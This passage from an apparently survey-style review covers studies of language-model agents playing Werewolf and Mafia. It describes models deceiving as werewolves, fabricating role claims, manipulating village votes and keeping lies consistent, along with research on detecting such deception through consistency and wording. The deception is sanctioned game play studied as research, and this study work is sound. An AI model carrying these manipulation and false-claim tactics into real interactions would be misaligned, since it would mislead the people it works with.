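Accusations in a full game come with many other signals. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) removed most of these signals by using Mini-Mafia, a game for one werewolf, one Seer and two ordinary villagers. On the only night, the werewolf always kills an ordinary villager and the Seer always checks the werewolf. The three survivors each speak twice, in random order and in at most 200 characters, and then vote without seeing one another's choices. The village side wins if it exiles the werewolf.

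The Seer knows who the werewolf is, but the werewolf denies it, and the two normally vote for each other. The remaining villager therefore decides the game by choosing which of them to believe. A random guess would be right half the time.

Costa and Vicente describe each model with three numbers: m for deceiving as the werewolf, d for disclosing what it knows as the Seer, and v for responding as the villager. If p is the werewolf's chance of winning, their formula is

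log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

If the werewolf and the Seer are equally skilled, m − d is 0 and p is 50%. If m − d is −1, the werewolf wins 27% of games when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2.

Costa and Vicente call v "detection", but in their formula a higher v helps whichever of the two speakers is more skilled. If m − d were +1, raising v from 1 to 2 would raise the werewolf's chance from 73% to 88%. A higher v therefore helps a villager find the truth only when the Seer is the more skilled speaker.

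Ten models played 14,000 games in 140 combinations, with one model filling at least two of the three seats in each combination. The researchers fitted the formula to four fifths of the combinations and predicted the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every one. The mean squared error was 0.0073, a typical miss of 8 or 9 percentage points. Chance alone would cause misses of 4 or 5 points in batches of 100 games.

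The paper compares this error with 0.0312, which it gives as the error for always guessing 50%. But its published win counts give an error of about 0.052 for that guess, and 0.031 for always guessing the average win rate. The formula therefore beats a stronger baseline than the paper states. No test covers games among three different models.

### Whether the skills go together

To compare the models more simply, Costa and Vicente put each one in a single seat and let another model play the other two, using five such partners and 100 games with each. These are the resulting win rates for the side the tested model was on:

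| Model | Deceiving (werewolf) | Detecting (villager) | Disclosing (Seer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 56% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 58% | 50% |
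| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% | 23% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. Grok 3 Mini is clearly the best villager. Costa and Vicente name GPT-5 Mini the best discloser, but its small lead over the next four models could be due to chance. DeepSeek V3.1 has the highest win rate as the werewolf, again by a small margin.

Across the ten models, the rankings for the three skills correlate only loosely, at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 would mean identical orders. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate. Claude Sonnet 4 shows the clearest mismatch, as it is among the better werewolves and Seers but does no better as a villager than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

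The rankings also depend on the prompt. When the researchers cut it from roughly 800 words to 12, the new deception scores correlated with the original ones at only about 0.5. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to current models.

In one printed game, a player makes the mistake that the Bayesian example is meant to prevent. Bob, the real Seer, says he checked Alice and found the werewolf. Alice replies that she is the Seer and that she checked Diana and found a villager. Diana, played by DeepSeek V3.1, takes this as proof, saying "my role confirms her investigation", and votes Bob out. But Alice was the only werewolf, so she knew without checking that Diana was not one.

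### Whether votes follow from stated beliefs

In another of the printed games, Claude Sonnet 4 plays the villager and says it is leaning towards believing the Seer, but then votes to eliminate her, and the werewolf wins. If models often did this, their stated beliefs would be weak evidence of how they play.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the connection between models' beliefs and decisions using transcripts from Kaggle Game Arena. At 500 points in the games, they showed nine models everything one village-side player could see. The models then answered 16 separate questions about whether a particular player was a werewolf. Three asked for the likelihood: as a number, as one of five ranges, and in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for decisions.

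One question asked simply whether the model would vote the player out if this were the last vote of the game. The other 12 decisions came in matched sets of three, which should produce the same answer from anyone who acts on a fixed probability. One set looks like this:

- Vote the player out if the probability of a werewolf is at least 33.3%.
- Accept a bet that wins 2 points if the player is a werewolf and loses 1 if not.
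- Vote on the assumption that sparing a werewolf costs twice as much as exiling an innocent player.

A model that puts the probability at 40% should answer yes to all three. The bet, for instance, would gain an average of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points. At 30%, it would lose an average of 0.1 points, and the model should answer no to all three.

Smolin and Wilder fitted a statistical model that assigns each case a single hidden number, the degree of belief. They estimated this number from a language model's answers to the likelihood questions and used it to predict the decisions, then estimated it from the decisions to predict the answers. Their main score is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable language models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 across Werewolf and the study's two other subjects. For the best models, the single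 stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Weaker models' decisions followed their stated probabilities only loosely, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to cast an equivalent vote. Both effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the study. Llama 3.1 70B gave usable answers to all 16 questions in only 63% of the Werewolf cases, so its results come from a selected subset of cases.

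The results make Yang and colleagues' reported shifts more credible for frontier models than for the small ones that supplied much of their data. GPT-5.6 Luna took part in both studies. But the consistency test doesn't measure accuracy. A model that wrongly gave Player 3 a 90% chance of being a werewolf would look perfectly consistent if it answered every question accordingly. The questions were also hypothetical, and a player in a real game has other reasons for voting, such as going along with the majority.

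A model's belief can also change with its reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times and then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Players running on the same model may therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

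### From making a claim to judging one

Most models can claim a role when needed. In Mini-Mafia, GPT-5 Mini announced its check in the first round of 99.8% of its games as the Seer. Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of games, which helps explain why its side won only 23%. Nearly every werewolf made a counter-accusation when the Seer exposed it.

The timing of a claim is harder to assess. Mini-Mafia has no second night, so the Seer doesn't face the trade-off in longer versions between claiming early and waiting for another check. The order of speaking does matter in Mini-Mafia. Seers won 71.7% of games when they spoke last, compared with 64.6% overall, and werewolves gained about 6 points from speaking last.

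Werewolves challenged Seers for revealing too early or too late. In one printed game, the werewolf asks why a real Seer would reveal so soon, and in a longer game, the werewolf asks why the Seer didn't begin with her result. Both werewolves won. Bad timing may also be one reason Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse as the Seer in *Game Arena*.

An honest claim usually helps the Seer. In Agarwal and colleagues' games, other players' average suspicion of the Seer fell from 57% before she revealed information to 49% afterwards, although the study's inconsistent counts make these figures uncertain. In Mini-Mafia, the side with the Seer won nearly two thirds of games. Success depends heavily on the listener, ranging from 54% to 84% among villagers.

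When deciding whom to believe, agents are weakest at judging between rival claims. In Zelai Xu's experiment, a villager played by a prompted language model usually abstained when two players claimed to be the Seer. Agents that do choose may believe a claim because it is stated firmly or includes a fact that any werewolf would know.

Asking for reasons can help expose a false claim. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (2026) includes a five-player game in which a betrayer, who sides with the werewolf, claims to be the Seer and accuses the real Seer. Another player asks why he chose to check her. He answers that she had been quick to counter his claim, but the check would have happened the night before, when nobody had claimed a role yet. One of the others still wonders whether he is confused rather than lying.

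Frontier models may do better, since they resisted accusations from werewolves they did not already trust. But a false Seer claim is harder to dismiss than a bare accusation because it comes with an invented check. Yang and colleagues leave role claims to future work, so it is still unknown whether these models would side with Player 3.

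## Voting together

Even if most of the village side believes Player 3, its members still have to put their votes on the same person. This is easier for the werewolves, because they know each other and can wait to see which village-side player is at risk of being voted out, then add their votes.

### Seven votes

Suppose the Doctor in the invented game saved Player 4, so all seven players are alive on the first day. Players 2 and 5 are the werewolves, and Player 3 is the Seer. Players 3 and 4 vote for Player 5, while Players 1 and 6 vote for Player 2. Player 7 believes Player 5's counter-claim and votes for Player 3, as do both werewolves. The last column shows what happens if Players 1, 3, 4 and 6 all vote for the same werewolf.

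| Candidate | Votes if they split | Votes if they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2, werewolf | 2 | 0 |
| Player 5, werewolf | 2 | 4 |
| Player 3, Seer | 3 | 3 |

Four of the five village-side votes name a werewolf either way, but when they split, the village exiles its Seer.

If those four players each chose between the two werewolves by coin toss, all four would agree with probability 1/8. They would split 3–1 with probability 1/2, which ties a werewolf with the Seer. If a random draw settles ties, a werewolf leaves 3/8 of the time and the Seer 5/8. The split endangers the Seer only because one villager is mistaken. If that villager also voted for a werewolf, one werewolf would get at least three votes and the Seer only two.

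The share of votes that name a werewolf therefore measures only part of what matters, but some models do poorly even on this measure. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play Werewolf and other games. GPT-5-mini's villagers cast 77% of their votes for a werewolf and GPT-4o's 76%, compared with 43% for random voting. The four smallest models did not reliably beat chance.

GPT-5-mini also wrote a strategy guide from the rules alone, and it made the model's play worse. The guide recommends "probe votes", in which a player announces a vote for someone to see who defends them. Villagers who followed it put 48% of their votes on a werewolf, down from 68%, and won 40% of 60 games, down from 63%. A likely reason is that a village has only two or three exile votes, too few to use one for gathering information.

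### The sheriff

One remedy is to let somebody name the target. Du and Zhang (2024), in *Helmsman of the Masses?*, added a sheriff to the seven-player game to study opinion leadership, meaning one player's influence on what the others believe and do. The sheriff decides which neighbour speaks first, speaks last himself, and recommends a vote. The players work much like Zelai Xu's agents, and each gives every other player a reliability score from 1 to 10. Du and Zhang used two measures:

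- The trust ratio is the others' average reliability score for the sheriff, divided by their average score for one another. If they give the sheriff 7 and each other 6, it is 1.17.
- Decision change is the share of the other players who were going to vote differently from the sheriff before he spoke, and then vote as he does. The program collects a provisional vote from everyone just before his speech. If one player out of five comes over to the sheriff's choice, decision change is 0.2.

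In the main experiment, the program secretly picked the sheriff and told the players that they had elected him. Each tested model was sheriff in 30 games, and GLM-3, a commercial model from the Chinese company Zhipu, played the other six seats.

| Sheriff | Trust ratio | Decision change | Any change of vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
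| Baichuan2-13B | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| InternLM-20B | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Yi-34B | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| GLM-3 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4 | 1.17 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

Only the three largest models earned more trust than the players around them. Low trust did not always mean low influence, since Mistral-7B had the lowest trust ratio and the highest decision change.

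The last column makes the influence figures look even weaker. About half the players changed their vote after the sheriff spoke, but at most 28% of those changes went to his candidate. With six players alive, each has six options, counting abstention, so random changes would land on the sheriff's choice about one time in six, or one in four with four players alive. Most of the measured influence could therefore be noise. Du and Zhang would have needed to collect two votes with no speech in between to rule that out.

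Being sheriff made players somewhat more trusted. When one model played every seat, the office raised the trust ratio of a GLM-3 werewolf from 0.90 to 1.00 and that of a GLM-4 werewolf from 0.96 to 1.05, while the Seer gained only about half as much. The office may therefore hurt the village as well as help it, since it also makes werewolves more believable.

A sheriff also doesn't help the village if he names no one. In one printed game, the werewolves disagree about whom to kill, so all seven players reach the first vote. The Seer has found a werewolf overnight but doesn't say so. The sheriff, an ordinary villager, proposes that everyone "continue to observe". Four players abstain and one votes against the sheriff. The other two, including the Seer, vote against the Guard, who is exiled.

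Eight students then played five games each with six GLM-3 agents, one of which was the sheriff. The students trusted the sheriff more than the agents had (a ratio of 1.34 compared with 1.05), but their decision change was lower (0.08 compared with 0.13). With only 40 games, the 0.08 probably comes from a handful of votes, so the students may have been no harder to sway than the agents. All eight said they could easily recognise the agents, which kept urging others to share information instead of analysing the game. Some agents also accused players of staying silent when those players had not yet had a turn to speak.

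In about 20 further games, a student played the sheriff, and decision change rose to 0.23, well above any model's score. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones.

### Persuasive and compliant models

A player without a title might still lead the vote by arguing forcefully, or help the group settle on a vote by listening. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, tried to measure these tendencies before the game begins. Their questionnaire has 70 items about situations like negotiating, public speaking and everyday decisions. They adapted ten from psychological research, and twelve language models wrote the rest. A model's score is its average over all the items, on a scale from 0 (compliant) to 100 (persuasive).

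This is a single scale, so a model can't score as both a good persuader and a good listener. The scores were also close together near the persuasive end, from 86.0 for GLM 4 to 94.6 for Kimi K2, so even the "compliant" models mostly chose the persuasive answer. The differences are stable, though, since a model's score varied by only about 1 or 2 points between runs.

Wenwen He and colleagues then had the models play an eight-player game with two werewolves, a Seer, a Witch and four ordinary villagers. With roles dealt at random, models nearer the persuasive end won 40% to 51% of their games, and those nearer the compliant end won 54% to 57%. The more compliant models also guessed more roles correctly. Each win rate comes from 72 games and has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the two ranges could easily overlap in a longer test.

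Next, the team fixed the roles in six line-ups and ran 20 games with each. The role assignments below are inferred from the role-guessing rates that the paper gives for each company and role.

| Werewolves | Seer and Witch | Village side wins |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, both | Zhipu, ByteDance | 90% |
| OpenAI, both | Google, Alibaba | 90% |
| Zhipu, ByteDance | Anthropic, DeepSeek | 80% |
| Google, Alibaba | OpenAI, both | 75% |
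| Zhipu, ByteDance | OpenAI, both | 55% |
| Anthropic, DeepSeek | Zhipu, ByteDance | 55% |

The team concludes that persuasive werewolves draw attention and get caught, while compliant ones blend in. This is sensible and fits the finding from Eckhaus's games that the most talkative player was the most likely to leave. But the OpenAI pair was GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, and GPT-3.5 is by far the oldest model in the study, so the village may have won 90% of those games because one of the werewolves was weak. The Zhipu and ByteDance models, which scored lowest on the questionnaire, won 45% of their games as werewolves in one line-up and 20% in another, where only the village side's seats had changed. That gap could be luck, but it does not support the theory.

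The word "predict" in the paper's title is too strong. The team compares groups of models and gives no figure for how closely a model's score tracks its results. It also judges results by who won, which depends on night kills and the Witch's potions as well as on the group's votes.

There is less evidence about people. Human participants scored lower than the models, which puts them nearer the compliant end of the scale, and their scores varied more. Twelve of them qualified for games in which one person joined seven models. The village side won 7 of 10 games with a human on its team, and the werewolves won 8 of 10 with a human on theirs. The werewolves won only 9 of 20 games with the matching line-up of models alone, so they did better with a human, as the theory predicts, but there were too few games to establish the effect. The researchers did not check whether people with higher scores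 did better or worse than people with lower ones, so the scale has not yet been shown to predict anything about an individual human player.

### A player who wants to leave

In the ordinary game, the village should usually exile the players who look suspicious. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) makes suspicion an unreliable guide by adding a Jester, who wins if the others vote him out and loses if he dies at night or survives to the end. If he wins, the villagers and werewolves both lose. The other nine players are two werewolves, a Doctor and six ordinary villagers. There is no Seer, whose checks would make it easier to tell the roles apart.

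One model played all ten seats, in ten games per condition. In half the conditions, the model wrote down after each game what had worked for the Jester, and the next game's Jester read these notes before playing. The other players received no notes.

| Model | Jester learns | Werewolves help exile the Jester on day 1 | Jester wins | Village side wins | Werewolves win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
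| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The Jester won 33 of the 60 games, or 55%. (Mittal's summary gives 60–70%, which is true of only four of the six conditions.)

Voting out a suspicious player can still be a reasonable gamble for a villager. If both werewolves and the Jester look equally suspicious, the top suspect is a werewolf two times in three, and the village loses a player most nights while it waits. A werewolf can't justify the vote this way, because he knows who his partner is. Any other suspicious player must be innocent or the Jester, and exiling the Jester loses the game at once. He could be voting with the crowd to avoid attention, but that is a poor reason to help exile the Jester.

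The werewolves' votes also strongly affect whether the Jester is exiled. After one night kill, nine players are alive and an exile takes five votes. Assuming the Jester doesn't vote for himself, five of the six village-side players must vote for him if neither werewolf does, but only three if both do.

The prompts had warned every role that a suspicious player might be the Jester, but the models seem to have voted for whoever looked most suspicious without considering what that player stood to gain. The players rated Jesters and werewolves about equally suspicious, between 0.65 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and villagers and Doctors between 0.22 and 0.51. The models could recognise odd behaviour but could not distinguish the motives behind it. When Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the finished games and guess the roles, it identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than picking one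 of the four roles at random.

Mittal also counts it as self-sabotage when werewolves kill the Jester at night. That seems harsh, because the kill removes a rival who could end the game, even if it brings the werewolves no closer to parity. The first-day votes are clearer evidence of self-sabotage.

A control with GPT-4.1 supports this account. When an ordinary villager replaced the Jester, the village side won all 11 games, compared with about a third with the Jester. Voting out the most suspicious player works well when only werewolves behave suspiciously. A model can therefore identify werewolves reliably in the standard game, as GPT-5-mini did, without reasoning about anyone's aims.

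The effect of self-learning is much less clear. It seemed to help the Jester in DeepSeek's and Llama's games and to hurt slightly in GPT-4.1's, but ten games per condition are too few to trust any of these changes. Mittal reran GPT-4.1 with about 30 games per condition and assigned roles at random, whereas each name had kept the same role throughout the main runs. In the rerun, the Jester's win rate rose with learning instead of falling, from 63% to 93%, and the share of games in which a werewolf voted for him on the first day rose from 72% to 93%.

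About 71% of the lessons in DeepSeek's notes were about imitating a werewolf, and one advised the Jester to draw suspicion by voting against the consensus. Nobody tested whether werewolves or villagers with their own notes would learn not to vote him out.

### Fast agreement

Groups of models usually agree quickly. In Werewolf Arena, voting entropy fell during each debate, and a majority formed within about five statements. In Game Arena, voting-success scores were close to 1 for every model. Quick agreement could mean that the players had pooled what each of them noticed, or that one player confidently made a wrong claim early on and the others repeated it.

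In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 play Mafia in groups of 8 to 100, mostly without a Seer, and compared different ways of communicating. In some games, all players wrote statements at the same time and then read each other's. In others, they spoke in turn after hearing the earlier statements. In still others, they stayed silent. Players always voted simultaneously.

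| | Statements written at the same time | Statements made in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Days when at least 75% of votes went to one player | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| How often those landslides hit a werewolf, relative to chance | 2.53 times | 1.08 times |
| Later statements that named the first speaker | 18% | 49% |
| How often the group exiled the first speaker, relative to chance | 1.00 times | 1.66 times |

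Landslide votes were equally common in both formats, but players voted out a werewolf far more often in those landslides when they had written their statements independently. These games are the best evidence that agreement can pool information when players talk simultaneously and spread an error when they talk in turn. Simultaneous talk beat silence in all nine group sizes and line-ups, while talking in turn did so in only three.

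However, the players didn't always follow the first speaker. When players spoke in turn and the first accused someone, later speakers mentioned the accused more often than in simultaneous games, but fewer voted against that player. The group exiled the accused 38% of the time, compared with 53% in simultaneous games. More often, the discussion focused on the first speaker, who was usually innocent. Landslide votes also account for only about two-fifths of the accuracy lost to turn-taking, so voting was less accurate on other days too.

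Seeing earlier votes can have a similar effect outside games. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), several models voted on the best answer to difficult science questions. The answer that received the first vote won 68% of the time when the models could see the votes already cast, compared with 54% when they could not. This is good evidence that the models herded, but it doesn't show that herding led them to wrong answers, since the first choice may have been right.

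Following an early speaker is sensible if she knows something the others don't. In one of Wenwen He's printed games, the Seer speaks first and hints that her information from the night points to Player 8, who is a werewolf. Three other players ask to hear from him, and all six village-side players vote for him. The danger, as with the trained village side that repeated its Seer's words, is that players might also follow a werewolf who speaks first.

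Speaking at the same time also stops liars from copying earlier speakers. In the first simultaneous games, 91% of the innocent players opened by saying they were innocent, but 30% of the werewolves did, so not saying it was a clue. The groups exiled a werewolf on the first day in 13 of 23 games, about three times the rate expected by chance. When players spoke in turn, 2% of werewolves claimed innocence if nobody before them had, compared with 39% if three others had.

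The clue did not last once Huang and Xiao let players rewrite their strategy notes after each game and carry them into the next. Within two or three games, the share of innocent players who opened with the statement fell to 21%, and the accuracy of first-day votes later settled at about 1.2 times chance. In a separate test with 16 players, groups that carried notes from 60 games mostly did worse than groups with no notes. These results all come from one small model with extended reasoning switched off, and a stronger model might have kept the helpful habit.

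## Keeping a lie consistent from day to day

A werewolf who survives the first vote has to tell the same story the next morning. An honest villager can answer most questions about yesterday by recalling what happened, but a werewolf also has to remember which role he claimed, which results he invented, how he voted and what reasons he gave. His story must fit his partner's. He also knows whom the werewolves attacked, even when nobody died, and has to speak as if he didn't.

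A lie also gets riskier with time because deaths and exiles confirm or rule out what players could only guess before. In an invented game with eight players, Players 2 and 5 are the werewolves, Player 3 is the Seer, Player 6 is the Doctor, and the other four are ordinary villagers. The moderator reveals the role of anyone the village exiles, but not of anyone who dies at night. On the first night, the werewolves happen to kill the Seer.

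- Day 1: Player 5 claims to be the Seer and says that he checked Player 2 and found him innocent. Nobody makes a counter-claim, because the real Seer is dead. The village exiles Player 7, an ordinary villager.
- Day 2: Player 4 has died in the night. Player 5 needs a second result, so he says that he checked Player 1 and found him innocent, which happens to be true. Players 1, 6 and 8 vote out Player 2 all the same, and the moderator reveals that he was a werewolf.
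- Day 3: Player 1 has died in the night, leaving Players 5, 6 and 8. A Seer's checks are never wrong, so no real Seer could have found Player 2 innocent. If Players 6 and 8 remember the first day's report, they exile Player 5 and win.

If Player 5 had vouched for Player 1 on the first day, no later event could have disproved his claim. He would still have had to explain why the werewolves let a self-declared Seer live. He couldn't have said the Doctor saved him, because someone else died on each of the two nights after he claimed to be the Seer.

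### Misleading the village on a second day

In 2025 the French start-up Foaster ran a round-robin among seven models, which gives some idea of how long werewolves can keep a village misled. The Decoder reported that each pair played 10 matches, for a total of 210 games. Each game has six players: two werewolves, a Seer, a Witch and two ordinary villagers. One model plays both werewolves and the other plays the village side. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor, who breaks tied votes.

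Foaster gave each model one Elo rating for playing as a werewolf and another for playing on the village side. It also calculated a manipulation rate, the share of days on which the village exiled one of its own players while the model played the werewolves.

| Model | Elo as werewolf | Elo as village side | Manipulation rate, day 1 | Manipulation rate, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 | 93% | 93% |
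| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1168 | 1091 | 53% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 | 1273 | 50% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1107 | 1239 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1077 | 1274 | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | 1030 | 14% | 0% |

The "manipulation rate" can overstate the werewolves' influence, since a village can exile an innocent player without being manipulated. After one night kill, two of the five survivors are werewolves, so a random exile would hit a village-side player 60% of the time, or 67% if the Witch saves the victim. Only GPT-5 clearly turned the vote in its favour. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 60% on the first day is about what random exiles would produce, and the five models below it did worse.

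The decline on the second day is less certain. Each model played the werewolves in about 30 games, five against each opponent. Even if all 30 had reached a second day, the standard error would be about 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16-point fall and about 12 for Kimi-K2's 23-point fall. The 95% interval for GPT-5's first-day figure runs from about 79% to 98%. GPT-5's werewolves also had slightly easier opposition, because they were the only ones that never played against a GPT-5 village.

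Games that reach a second day are also unusual. If the first kill succeeds and the village then exiles one of its own, two werewolves face two opponents, and the next kill wins the game. A second day normally follows only if the village has already exiled a werewolf or the Witch has used a potion. The second column of rates therefore leaves out many of the werewolves' quickest wins and includes games in which one werewolf has to explain why he defended a partner everyone now knows was a werewolf.

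Foaster's researchers attribute the decline to the amount of information that builds up during a game. That is plausible, but selection could also explain part of the decline. GPT-5's 93% on the second day is still impressive, since exiling a player at random would then remove a village-side player between 50% and 75% of the time, unless the Witch has poisoned someone.

Newer models have since replaced all seven. Foaster later added three more, and the best werewolf among them, a fast version of Grok 4, had a rating of 1242, far below GPT-5's. No newer study seems to have repeated the day-by-day measurement.

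### Slips in the story

Foaster's printed games contain several slips of the kind that Player 5 has to avoid. After a night without a death, a werewolf named Hugo, played by Kimi-K2, wondered aloud why the werewolves had attacked Alice, which only the werewolves and the Witch could know. When Alice asked how he knew, Hugo said that he was the Witch and had saved her. This fitted the evidence and gained him some time, but the real Witch now knew he was lying and eventually poisoned him. The bluff can also succeed. The Decoder mentions a false Witch claim by Kimi-K2 that got the real Witch eliminated.

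Contradictions can also get a player on the village's side exiled for hiding a role. In another game, a Witch named Oscar announced on the first day that the Witch had saved Katia. When Katia identified him as the Witch, he denied it and argued that a real Witch would never reveal whom she had saved. Another player pointed out that Oscar had just done so, and the village exiled him.

A bad lie can still work if the listener forgets or ignores what she knows. With two werewolves and two village-side players left, a werewolf named Liam thanked the Witch for saving him the night before. The Witch, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, had saved somebody else, but she confirmed his story and concluded that the other village-side player must be a werewolf.

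### Measuring lies and suspicion separately

To study deception one statement at a time, Agarwal and colleagues built WOLF, the modified version of Werewolf Arena in which the werewolves won 70 of 100 games. After every statement, the speaker privately labels it honest or deceptive. A deceptive statement gets one of four labels:

- An omission leaves out something relevant.
- A distortion exaggerates or twists something true.
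- A misdirection draws attention elsewhere.
- A fabrication is entirely false.

The other players give the same statement a suspicion score from 0 to 1, so WOLF can measure how often a role deceives separately from how well the others notice.

Each listener also keeps a running level of suspicion for every player:

new level = 0.7 × latest score + 0.3 × old level

Suppose Player 1's suspicion of Player 5 is 0.5, and Player 5 then says something that scores 0.9. The suspicion rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If Player 5's next statement sounds harmless and scores 0.3, it falls to 0.44, below where it started. Two statements after the suspicious one, that statement has a weight of only about 6%. The formula suits a listener who responds to the latest impression, but it is a poor way to track whether a player's story today fits the one he told two days ago.

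Agarwal and colleagues report that suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of villagers and the Doctor stayed between 44% and 46%. This suggests that werewolves find it harder to look innocent as a game goes on. But at the average rate of 1.6 points per round, a 10-point rise would take about six rounds, and games lasted only 3.4 nights on average, so the last part of the trend probably comes from a few long games. The study's final table of suspicion also doesn't match the trend. It shows villagers suspecting werewolves (46%) less than the Seer (54%) or the Doctor (52%).

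The detection scores are weak compared with simple guessing. When players called a statement deceptive, the speaker's own label agreed about 72% of the time. But speakers had labelled about 69% of all statements deceptive, so flagging statements at random would have worked almost as well. Overall accuracy was 52%, below the roughly 69% a player would have scored by calling every statement deceptive.

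The speakers' labels for their own statements are doubtful. Villagers called 71% of theirs deceptive, nearly the same share as the werewolves' 76%, apparently because they counted caution and hedging as deception. The study's summary, however, says that werewolves deceived in only 31% of their turns. The paper also says that players catch fabrications more reliably than omissions, but in its table they flagged 40% of fabrications, compared with 57% of omissions and 51% of honest statements.

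Some of the conflict may come from mixing two sets of games. The detailed results cover 324 statements at an average of 32.4 per game, which makes 10 games, not 100. Agarwal and colleagues do not name the model that played. Scoring lying and detection separately is a good idea, but these numbers can't establish whether the models are better at lying or at detection.

### What werewolves' language gives away

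A werewolf's wording might also give him away, even if his story is consistent. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for such signs in 150 Chinese games among 12 models. Each game has 12 players, including three ordinary werewolves and a wolf king, who can shoot another player when he dies. The village side has four ordinary villagers, a Seer, a Witch, a Hunter and a Guard.

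Cui's team compared 1,394 statements by ordinary werewolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. They left out special roles because a Seer talks about checks and a Witch about potions, so comparing whole teams would partly measure differences between roles. They counted words in 12 categories and adjusted for which model produced each statement and how long it was.

The werewolves used more words expressing certainty, more expressing uncertainty, and fewer aggressive words. They also referred more to themselves and to others. These differences are too small to help anyone judge a single speech. The gap in certainty words, 0.074 matches per 100 words, amounts to one extra match in about 1,350 words, and the platform cuts every speech off at 240 characters.

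Werewolves also seemed more emotional, but that result depended on a single word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". When the researchers removed it from their dictionary, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002. The word doesn't show agitation when a werewolf uses it to argue that two reports match too well.

People's judgements of whole statements were more informative. Three readers, who knew neither the role nor the model, rated 392 statements from 0 to 3. After the same adjustments, the werewolves scored higher on four qualities:

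| Quality | Werewolves' extra points |
|---|---|
| Explaining or defending themselves more than the situation required | 0.42 |
| Presenting themselves as fair or reliable | 0.32 |
| Focusing on their own position | 0.26 |
| Emotional emphasis | 0.19 |

The readers found no clear difference in how much more certain werewolves sounded than their evidence justified. Using a dictionary to count words like "definitely" doesn't show whether the speaker has grounds for certainty.

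Cui and colleagues then gave five language models single statements and asked which side the speaker was on. Each judge first saw two labelled examples from each role, taken from other games by the same model. On 480 statements, half from werewolves, the judges were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The test doesn't measure consistency, because a judge who sees only one statement can't notice that it contradicts one from the day before.

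The researchers do not claim to have found a mechanism specific to deception. Nobody checked which statements were false, and a player's role does not settle this, because werewolves may state facts and villagers may be wrong. Werewolves also know and want different things from villagers, and either difference could affect how they speak. Being able to tell two groups apart by their language therefore does not prove that one of them is lying. A simple text classifier separated werewolves, including the wolf king, from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy, but it also separated the village side's special roles from ordinary villagers with 90% accuracy.

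In an experiment with fixed conversations, six models wrote speeches for 200 moments at which a villager had spoken in the original games. Each model wrote one speech as an ordinary villager, one as a werewolf told to speak like a villager, and one as a werewolf told to avoid suspicion. Both werewolf versions contained more words expressing certainty than the villager version. But the experiment can't show whether the role or the instruction altered the wording, because the two changed together, and the werewolf speeches didn't have to be false.

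Some evidence suggests that the gap between the roles widens over a game. The difference in "emotional" words was larger from the third round onward than in the first, and it grew for nine of the 12 models. But later rounds include only the werewolves who have survived, and this measure is the one that depends on *tai*. Counting those words over a player's first three speeches also separated the sides better than counting them in the first speech alone, but this comparison has a similar weakness because players who died early never gave a third speech.

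### Summaries, characters and stored thoughts

Agent builders have mostly treated inconsistency as a memory problem. In AIWolfDial, the natural-language division of the AIWolf contest, judges rate whether a player's statements are consistent and whether its actions match its words. The 2026 rules allow lies and contradictions that make strategic sense for the player's role.

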